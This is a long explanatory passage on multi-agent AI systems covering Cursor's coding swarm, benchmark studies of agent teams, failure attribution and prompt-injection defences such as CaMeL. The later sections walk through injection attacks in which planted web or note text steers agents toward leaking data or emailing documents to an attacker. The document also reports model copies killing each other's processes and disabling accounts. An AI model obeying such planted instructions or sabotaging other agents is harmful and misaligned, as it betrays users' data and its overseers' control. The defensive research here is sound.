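The design that worked has two roles, planner and worker. A planner is responsible for all or part of the goal, and writes tasks but no code. If its part is too large, it starts other planners for smaller parts. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the program and talks to no one until it is done. It then writes a single report, the "handoff", covering what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the task. The harness sends the handoff to the planner that requested the work, even if that planner had considered its part finished.

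The browser swarm ran for a week and made about ten million tool calls. Cursor deliberately allowed some errors. When agents had to get every change right before submitting it, one typo could halt the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way.

Cursor noticed that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for programming, and began to pick a model for each role. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the newer version of the swarm, in which the strongest models generally plan and cheaper ones write the code. The harness therefore assigns each model's role in advance, whereas a cascade switches to a stronger model only when the cheap one has trouble.

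### Duplicate designs and competing edits

Two planners that didn't know about each other sometimes built the same thing in different ways in different parts of the program. Lin calls this "split-brain design". Cursor fixed it by instructing planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to make sure that no two parts of the tree decide the same question.

Planners that knew about each other could also disagree, and then kept undoing each other's changes to the same files. Merge software can't settle a disagreement about design. Cursor now has agents write their decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document. These references are checked by the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form that runs and rejects code with certain kinds of errors. If two documents conflict, another agent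 reconciles them, and the outcome reaches the dependent code through the references.

Workers also made conflicting changes to the same lines. Each was supposed to understand the other's work and combine the two versions, but they overwrote the other's change or gave up their own, so a neutral third agent now resolves these conflicts. Some files grew enormous through many small additions, and agents kept making conflicting changes to them. Workers can now flag such a file, and the harness blocks further changes until another agent has split it up.

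Agents also avoided changing core code, even when it was wrong. Lin attributes this to the agents' experience of working with people on existing programs. Cursor now lets an agent make a focused change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and adapts its own part, so no agent has to work out whom to inform. As in Schmidhuber's compressor, a mismatch reveals the problem even if no agent suspects its own work.

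Cursor also lets the agents keep a shared folder of lessons, the Field Guide. The harness gives every agent the guide's index page at the start, and a line limit forces the agents to choose what to keep. If one agent doesn't write down something unexpected, the next agent may well not expect it either. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements.

The design documents and the Field Guide are shared files, like the lock file that failed. They hold knowledge, which many agents can read at once, but the lock file recorded which agent had claimed which task, and every agent had to wait its turn to change it.

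### Reviewers with different evidence

Cursor tried several kinds of reviewer to catch errors before other work built on them. One saw the worker's full transcript, another saw only its output, and another saw only the program. Some reviewers ran on different models. None caught everything, but Lin found that reviewers that missed different errors complemented one another.

If each reviewer catches half of all errors and their misses are independent, three reviewers together catch 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If all three miss the same errors, they catch 50%, the same as one reviewer. Giving reviewers different evidence should make their misses overlap less. A reviewer with the transcript can see that the worker skipped a test, but might also accept the worker's mistaken reasoning. A reviewer with only the program can't be misled by that reasoning, but may not know what the worker was trying to do.

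Lin suspects that the reviews improved the results a lot, but Cursor hasn't published a test comparing results with and without them, or said how many errors each kind of reviewer caught.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

SQLite is a widely used database program with an 835-page manual. In July 2026, Cursor reported a test in which its swarm had to write a compatible database in the programming language Rust from the manual alone. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet.

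Cursor graded the swarm's work with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project that contains millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know it existed. Cursor ran the old and new versions of the swarm with the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. With more time, the new swarm reached 100% in all four configurations.

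| Planner | Workers | Cost to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

The Decoder article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* uses the two middle figures from Cursor's chart. The chart also lists $5,153 for Opus 4.8 alone and $20,057 for Fable 5 alone, but Cursor graded those two runs only informally.

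The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, and the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, nearly six times the Opus run's 2.6 billion. Averaged over planners and workers, a token in the GPT-5.5 run cost only about 1.4 times as much. Most of the difference between the runs' total costs therefore comes from how many tokens the agents read and wrote. The Decoder attributes the difference in worker costs almost entirely to Composer's lower price, but its token counts don't support that.

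A planner's choices can also affect how much its workers cost. The Fable planner cost slightly less than the Opus planner, despite being about twice the price per token, because it read and wrote much less. But its workers used several times as many tokens and, given the totals, must have cost more than $1,300. Perhaps its tasks were less detailed and left more for the workers to figure out. The difference could also be chance, since only one run was reported for each pair of models.

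The old and new swarms differed most clearly with Grok 4.5. The old swarm made 68,000 changes and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor stopped it during the second hour. In that time, 1,173 agents touched its most contested file. The swarm also built three separate packages for handling SQL, a database query language. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80%.

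The fall in conflicts is less impressive given that the new swarm also made far fewer changes. It made them at about one seventieth of the old rate, which would come to roughly 1,900 in four hours. It could have had as many as one conflict for every two changes, compared with about one per change before. The greater improvement is that the new swarm achieved more with far fewer changes. With Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one needed 9,908.

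### A task with an unusually complete test suite

Few programs come with a stable manual of this length and millions of test questions with known answers. The agents didn't see the test suite, so it couldn't guide their work, but it let Cursor measure progress precisely and know when a run had succeeded. In most projects, people are still deciding what they want, and no test can establish that a program is completely correct. A swarm that misunderstands such a project can produce a lot of wrong code before anyone notices.

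A perfect score also covers only part of what a database has to do. The sqllogictest suite checks whether queries return the right rows, and *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out that it doesn't test recovery from crashes, locking between programs or heavy simultaneous use. SQLite's developers have another suite, with 50,362 distinct test cases, that exercises every branch of the core program, and they run about 248.5 million tests before a release. Cursor's published code has no command-line tool and no locks to keep separate programs from interfering with each other. It also comes from the informally graded run with Opus 4.8 alone, so outsiders can't use it to check the four results in the table.

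Other features of the test favour Cursor. SQLite's source code is public, so the models very probably saw it in training, even though the agents couldn't open it during the test. Cursor also chose a task on which its old swarm had done badly. It changed many things at once, so readers can't tell from the comparison which repairs helped. Lin mentions in a footnote that Cursor had originally wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into "runaway spirals". There was no time to adjust the instructions, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

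Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. Composer is its own model, and Lin counts Grok 4.5 among the company's models too. SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, has bought Cursor. The Decoder's report relies on Cursor's figures, not independent measurements. Anthropic's 90.2% likewise comes from the company that sells the product, and OpenAI's documentation for its interface gives no performance figures.

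### Asking for help before or after the fact

| | Research in June 2025 | OpenAI's interface | Cursor's swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Objective, output format, tools and sources, boundaries | A task and as much of the parent's conversation as the parent chooses | A narrow task, design documents and the Field Guide |
| Report | Condensed findings or a reference to a file | The child's final answer | Code and one handoff, including concerns and departures from the task |
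| Escalation | In the report | By message at any time, or in the final answer | In the handoff; a neutral agent handles conflicting edits |
| Limits | Written rules about effort | Three active children by default; no fixed depth or total | None stated; engineers stopped a run that got out of hand |

The briefs reflect what each company trusts the parent agent to do. Anthropic has the lead agent spell out the task, while OpenAI lets the parent pass on its whole conversation, including any misunderstandings in it. Cursor relies least on the individual brief, because much of what a worker needs is in documents that every agent can read and that the compiler partly checks.

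Of the three systems, only OpenAI's lets a child agent ask its parent a question during a task. But a message doesn't start a turn, so a parent that has finished won't respond until something else starts one. The instructions OpenAI adds for every agent explain how to send messages but not when to ask for help. Messaging can also cause problems, as Anthropic found when its early agents kept distracting one another.

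Cursor's workers raise doubts only after acting. A worker with an unclear task picks an interpretation, writes the code and mentions the problem in its handoff, and the planner can then order a correction. This is reasonable for code, since an agent can undo almost any change and the wasted work may cost only a few cents. It would be a bad rule for a child agent that can send emails or delete a customer's records, because its parent would read about the doubt only after the harm was done.

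## Measured runs: what extra copies gain and how their reports fail

Anthropic's Research system beat a single agent by 90.2%, but such systems use nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Measuring what the extra copies contribute requires comparing a team with a single agent that has the same time or the same amount of computation. A team can outperform a single agent given the same time but do worse than one given the same computation, because ten agents working for an hour may use ten times as much computation as one.

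### Finishing sooner and finishing better

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with different numbers of agents. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model's system card, a report that Anthropic publishes with each model, describes the biggest gain between one agent and ten, and much smaller gains after that. With two hours to work, 100 agents scored far higher than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This suggests that beyond ten agents, the extra computation mostly produced similar results sooner.

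OpenAI has used far larger teams. In September 2026 it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the company hadn't checked because running thousands of agents is expensive. He attributes less than a tenth of the success to the use of many agents and most of the rest to the underlying model.

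A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that extra agents can do more than save time. As Understanding AI describes it, teams scored higher on some benchmarks than a single agent with plenty of time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. One plausible reason is that a lone agent may spend its extra time refining a bad approach, whereas a team can try several and drop the ones that score badly.

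But a single agent making several separate attempts would also try several approaches, so a fair test has to include such attempts. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that plan routes on a map. The team met the target in 39 of 40 runs, the single agent in 32, and the best of three separate attempts in 31. The team's median time was about the same as the single agent's, but it cost 23 cents a run, compared with 16 cents for the single agent. In a larger version with two floors, each team member saw only its own floor, while the single agent had both in one prompt. The team met both targets in 19 runs, the single agent in 9, and the best of six attempts in 16. Repeated attempts therefore closed most of the gap between the single agent and the team, though the team still ended with better plans.

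In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that could start workers scored higher on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, than the same model alone, but it cost more and took longer. It started four or five workers on average. Teams gained most on the easy tasks, which is discouraging if the goal of delegation is to solve problems too hard for one agent.

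Teams and separate attempts can be combined. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as making programs for graphics processors run faster. The best result from several teams of ten was better than the best from the same number of agents working separately, and the gap grew with the budget. These agents could call a scorer at any time, so picking the best result was easy. Without a scorer, someone has to judge which result is best, and may get it wrong.

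### How much faster ten agents work

Economists model the time saved by extra workers by assuming that n workers are n^λ times as fast as one. Doubling the workers halves the time if λ is 1 and saves no time if λ is 0. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it is lower when workers get in each other's way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is very much in line with estimates for human teams.

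If n agents finish n^λ times as fast as one agent working alone, they use n / n^λ = n^(1 − λ) times as many total agent-hours.

| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Agent-hours compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |

Ten agents would take two to just over three hours to do a task that takes one agent ten hours. The tenth agent adds only 16% to 36% as much as the first. If Ord's range also held for Opus 5.5, ten agents would need six to ten hours to do what 100 agents do in two.

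The formula covers speed and has no term for quality. It also puts no ceiling on the speedup, which is unrealistic when part of the work takes time regardless of the number of agents. Brown thinks swarms might speed up AI research threefold, but not a hundredfold any time soon. By the formula, a threefold gain needs only five to nine agents and a hundredfold gain needs between 720 and 10,000, and OpenAI has already run at least 10,000. The obstacle is presumably the experiments, which adding agents doesn't make any faster.

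Training could raise λ. Brown says OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another.

### Many children, little time saved

A parent can keep many children busy without finishing much sooner. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as parents on 400 problems of eight kinds. The parent could not use tools or answer by itself, so it had to delegate. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran the most children at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number.

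A parent that needs every report has to wait for the slowest child. Suppose four children take two minutes each and a fifth takes twelve. Running them in parallel takes twelve minutes instead of twenty. Splitting the twelve-minute job into three equal parallel parts cuts the run to four minutes, while splitting the two-minute jobs saves no time.

Gao and colleagues measure the time saved as the total time of all model and tool calls divided by how long the run took. Useless work can raise this figure. If a parent starts ten children on the same ten-minute search, the calls total 100 minutes and the run takes ten, which counts as a tenfold saving, even though one child would have finished just as soon. Someone training a model to delegate could avoid this by rewarding it for shortening the longest branch. Extra children would then increase the reward only if they took work away from the slowest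 one.

### One agent with the team's budget

A team of agents can lose its advantage over a single agent when both use the same amount of computation. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of four models on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. The researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including chains of agents and debates. With equal computation, the single agent was almost always the best or tied for best. The researchers attribute this to handoffs, each of which can lose information that a single agent would have kept.

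Gao and colleagues got a different result with Claude Haiku 4.5. They let a single agent reason and revise until it had used the same budget as the team. On writing long survey articles, the single agent scored 26.2 normally and 31.3 with the larger budget, while the team scored 40.5. The team also did better at answering questions about many documents and at collecting facts from the web. On the fourth task, working out why a computer system had failed, they don't claim an advantage for the team.

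The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The questions about documents came with more than 200,000 tokens of text on average, enough to fill the whole window of many models. A parent can easily divide that text by document, but a chain of reasoning has no such natural divisions. The team in *SwarmBench* could also choose its children from six models, so part of its lead may come from picking a better model for some of the work.

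A team can outperform a single agent while using fewer tokens. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) searched automatically for useful kinds of child agent for a programming agent, using the same 36-billion-parameter model for parent and children. On 300 recent faults in real programs, a single agent fixed 12.3% and a parent with two children fixed 20.0%. The team used 1.13 million tokens per fault and the single agent used 1.49 million, presumably because the parent did not have to keep every detail in its context throughout the task.

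However, better instructions raised the single agent's score to 16.3%. The team scored 3.7 points higher than that, a difference of 11 faults out of 300, and some of the difference could be due to chance. Children that people had designed for earlier systems did worse, at 14.0%. On an older set of faults, those children lowered the score from 49.8% to 47.4%, so dividing the work in a way that looks sensible can give worse results than not dividing it.

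Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares independent and coordinating agents that looked for security flaws in open-source programs. Anthropic assigned each independent agent a part of the code to search. The 45 coordinating agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look, while a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million.

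The independent agents found about three flaws per million tokens, and the swarm found about ten. But roughly half of the swarm's 266 flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from being free to search elsewhere, and independent agents could be given the same freedom. The swarm also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

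### When more agents make the work worse

Xu and colleagues tested teams of one to five children on the 300 faults. Teams with one child scored 16.3%, with two 20.0%, with three 16.3%, with four 16.7% and with five 13.7%. They attribute the decline to the overhead of communication and coordination. Each larger team added the next most useful child, so the extra children may also have been less helpful.

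Agents also have trouble working on shared files. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The changes each agent submitted had to be merged into the common program, and larger swarms merged a smaller share of them. The drop was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two models submitted 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and left most of them unfinished.

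Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files substantially and still merged their changes at a high rate. It made little difference whether Anthropic left the agents to organise themselves, assigned teams with set roles or named one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, even when the swarm coordinated its changes well.

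### Reports that the parent misuses

In a 2025 study known as MAST, Berkeley researchers sorted the failures in more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. According to NextGen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system*, 32.3% of the failures arose between agents. An agent might lose context in a handoff, send its results in the wrong format for the next one, or misinterpret another agent's request. The remaining two thirds had other causes, so perfect handoffs would not prevent them.

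Xu and colleagues read runs in which the team and the single agent had different outcomes. The team often did better because a child located the fault first and the edits stayed small. In a minority of cases, the team failed where the single agent succeeded, because the parent had accepted a wrong report as fact. For example, the child had found only part of the code that needed changing or had misunderstood the fault. Their system had no check between a child's report and the parent's next step, so later work built on the mistake. They suggest checks that take little extra work, such as having two children locate the fault separately.

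Combining reports seems harder for current models than handing out work. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade each parent on how it divided the task, how it chose and briefed its children, and how it used their reports. Parents scored lowest on using the reports, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The grades agreed fairly well with a human's, with a correlation of 0.73 for the use of reports.

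The grader's instructions describe bad delegation. A parent might give a child a role as vague as "help me think", or a task too broad for one agent to finish. It might wait for a report and then ignore it, or accept one child's report even though another's evidence contradicts it. Gao and colleagues didn't count how often each mistake occurred, so their results show that parents use reports badly but not which mistake is most common.

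The researchers extracted notes from earlier runs and put them in the parent's context. The notes contained workflows, practical tips and descriptions of how well each child model had actually performed. With GPT-5.4 as parent, they raised the score for explaining computer failures from 10.0 to 16.4. Leaving out the descriptions of the child models hurt performance the most, so knowing what a child is good at seems to matter more than general advice about delegating. Advice from one task can also be wrong for another, as when notes from the document questions lowered Haiku 4.5's score on web search from 19.1 to 11.4. Because the notes came from runs on the benchmark itself, the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

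### Facts that only one copy has

Anthropic measured how much a group loses when its members have to share facts by talking. Four agents discussed two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted for one. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had some facts of its own, which together would have shown that the other option was right.

A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. The groups failed either because an agent didn't mention its own facts or because the other agents gave those facts too little weight once they seemed to agree with each other. The equivalent in a delegation tree is a child that finds the one document contradicting all the others and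 doesn't report it, or a parent that is told about the document but goes with the majority.

A parent can also trust a report too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

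Telling a model to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout, but it would make the group of four even less likely to accept the decisive fact that only one member has. Overlapping reports are a better remedy because the parent can compare them. But they require more work, and they conflict with the usual advice to set strict boundaries between children when writing briefs. Those boundaries prevent duplicated work, but they also mean that no second child will read the page that the first one misreported.

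Briefs can contradict each other. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Each copy soon concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. A single parent that had written all three briefs could have spotted the conflict before starting any of the copies.

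### Copies that make the same choice

Voting and mutual review work best if the agents make different mistakes, but copies of one model often make similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their branch of the program "mvp-game-loop". When agents in another swarm were asked to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

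A shared name is harmless, but a shared choice had bad results in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. The agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity, and they all began sending requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents with different tasks, histories or underlying models would probably behave less alike. Anthropic didn't measure how often copies give the same wrong answer.

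Shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its copies err independently, a majority vote of 25 copies is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if half of the errors are shared, so that every copy gives the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, the vote can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many copies take part.

A comparison in *SwarmBench* fits this picture. The table gives scores out of 100.

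| Method | Questions about many documents | Causes of computer failures | Long survey articles | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 18.2 | 1.0 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, best of several attempts | 20.7 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Vote among six different models | 34.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 as parent, children from the same six | 48.8 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |

On the document questions, choosing the best of several attempts by one model barely improved on a single attempt, while a vote among six models nearly doubled the score. The best of the six scored only 20.1 alone, so one strong model can't explain the gain. But the two methods also select answers differently, so variety among the models may not explain the whole gap. On questions about the causes of computer failures, where each model was nearly always wrong, neither method got anything right.

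Mutual review has the same weakness as voting. Xu and colleagues suggest having two children search separately for a fault, and this check would therefore be stronger if the children ran different models.

### Finding the agent and the step

After a failed run, a developer needs to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and had experts label the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, the decisive step is the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then.

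Experts also find it hard to identify the step that caused a failure. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model that could search the complete record and was given the correct answer to the task named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the answer, its step accuracy fell to 26.1%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task to check its guesses raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

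Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, try to improve on this by reconstructing how the steps depend on one another. Their method works on an ordinary log:

1. A language model divides the run into subtasks. For each agent it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and got as a result, and it records which later steps used which outputs.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down what a correct result would have to satisfy. It compares the actual results with these criteria, starting from the end of the run, and looks more closely only at subtasks that fall short.
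3. For each suspicious step, it checks whether the inputs were already wrong. If they were, it follows the error back to its source. It ignores errors that a later step corrected.

The method was tested on 184 failed runs, 58 from a system with a fixed set of agents and 126 from teams that a program assembled for each task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right agent and the right step.

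| Method | Fixed system: agent | Fixed system: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| Statistics from repeated reruns | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| Causal graph | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

Giving a model only the log is a poor way to find the step that caused the failure, and for the assembled teams it did worse than guessing. Using the causal graph helps a great deal, but the method still picks the wrong step in seven out of ten runs of the fixed system. Rerunning the task many times found the right step more often but used about eight times as many tokens. A language model also builds the graph, so an invented link can misdirect the search. The method looks for a single cause, but some runs may fail because of many small errors.

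### Why an early wrong brief is hard to find

Chen and colleagues divided the failures of one system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, into three equal groups by when the decisive step occurred. The model identified that step in 8% of the earliest group, 19% of the middle group and 52% of the latest. Timing made little difference in the other two systems. Magentic-One has a planner that explores and replans at length, so an early mistake may not cause visible trouble until many steps later. Its failures are also concentrated in the early steps, when the planner divides the task and assigns the parts.

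When a child makes a mistake late in a run, the log usually contains a contradiction near it. If the child has the right brief and the right web page but reports the wrong number, a reader can see the mismatch by comparing two neighbouring log entries. If the brief is wrong, the later steps may all be consistent with one another. Suppose the user wants a gym that opens before seven, but the parent asks a child only for gyms nearby. The child correctly finds nearby gyms, a second child correctly checks the addresses, and the parent accurately summarises both reports. The only contradiction is between the brief and the user's original request, which may be dozens of pages apart in the log.

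It can also be unclear which agent should have caught a mistake. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the result has to be within a five-minute walk. The planner notes this condition at step 14, the agent that browses the web overlooks it at step 16, and the violation causes the failure at step 19. The planner may have passed the condition on badly, or the browsing agent may have been careless. The first problem calls for better briefs, and the second calls for a better browsing agent or a check on its results.

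Deciding this requires seeing exactly what the browsing agent was given. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from the record but left their outputs, the share of steps identified correctly fell from 30% to 19%. Developers who use OpenAI's multi-agent interface face a similar problem, because the tasks that parent agents write for their child agents arrive encrypted.

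## CaMeL: restricting what a copy that reads hostile text can send back

A child's report can go wrong by accident or because someone planted text for the child to read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three suppliers and email the comparison to a colleague. The root starts a child to summarise one supplier's website, and the page contains an injected instruction to send the user's price list to an outside address. The child has no email tool, so it can't obey, but it copies the instruction into its summary. The root does have an email tool, and it may trust the instruction more in its own child's report than it would have on a stranger's web page. If the root obeys, the attacker has used a tool that the child never had. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, where all agents share their tools, the child could send the price list itself.

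### How often planted instructions spread

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes earlier work by Lee and Tiwari in which one compromised agent infected others through ordinary messages. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that coordinating several agents increases the risk and reverses some safety trends seen in single agents, so a good result for one agent may not carry over to a team. In the six-agent system of *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through the user's interface succeeded 19% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator 28%. A successful attack on the orchestrator did the most damage, because the orchestrator then misdirected the other agents.

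How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the model. AgentDojo is a standard benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, in which attackers plant instructions in the material that tools return. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the benchmark's tools among two to four children under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no added defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

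GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite its zero, because these attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adapting by having a language model rewrite each injected instruction over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

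Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 87.5% when the user left the actions to be specified in the text the model read, as in "do everything on the to-do list at this address". The second figure comes from only 24 cases. Still, a parent that writes a vague brief may make its child easier to hijack as well as less useful.

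Low attack success rates add up across a delegation tree, just as small error rates in reports do. If 1.5% of hostile pages succeed and twenty children each read one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%, assuming the attacks are independent. An attacker can also keep trying until one works.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed a different approach, which doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. It divides the assistant into two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller passes material between them and stores it under names such as VAR1.

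If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the actual email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

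The privileged model never reads the email or the summary, so an instruction in either can't reach it. Recursive language models also keep reports in variables, but their root model can print any of them. In CaMeL, the controller has to prevent the privileged model from reading the reports.

Willison allows one exception, for a quarantined model that has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of them and pass it on. An attacker who fully controls a child with eight permitted labels can make it return the wrong label but can't add any text. This resembles Christiano's hope of dividing an input into pieces too small to contain an attack, except that the controller limits what the child sends back.

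Under this pattern, an attacker can still change the data that the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to look up both and send the document. But the quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

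### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system in detail. For the request about Bob, the privileged model would write a program roughly like this:

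```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = extract(notes, "Bob's address", type = email address)
title    = extract(notes, "document Bob asked for", type = text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

The privileged model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to write all five lines before anything opens the notes, so an instruction in the notes can't add a sixth.

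The harness runs the program in a restricted version of Python. At each `extract` line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value of the stated type. This is easier than planning, so a smaller model can do it. If that model runs on the user's own computer, the company that runs the privileged model never sees the notes.

The harness also keeps a record for every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, the record lists where the value came from and who may read it. `address` and `title` come from the notes, and `document` depends on `title`, so it depends on the notes too. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function written in advance) receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

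If the notes contain an instruction that gives an outside address as Bob's, and the quarantined model obeys it, `address` holds the attacker's address when the harness reaches the last line. A policy can require that anyone receiving a private document already has permission to read it. The outside address isn't on the document's list of readers, so the harness refuses to send the email or asks the user to approve it, without a model having to judge whether the notes look suspicious.

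### The cost in completed tasks

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, report that CaMeL's own main result on AgentDojo was 77% of tasks solved with provable security, against 84% for an undefended system. Independent tests have found losses much larger than those seven points.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking, chat and travel tasks. The table gives percentages, and the attacks are the rewritten ones.

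| Model | Tasks solved, no defence | Tasks solved, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

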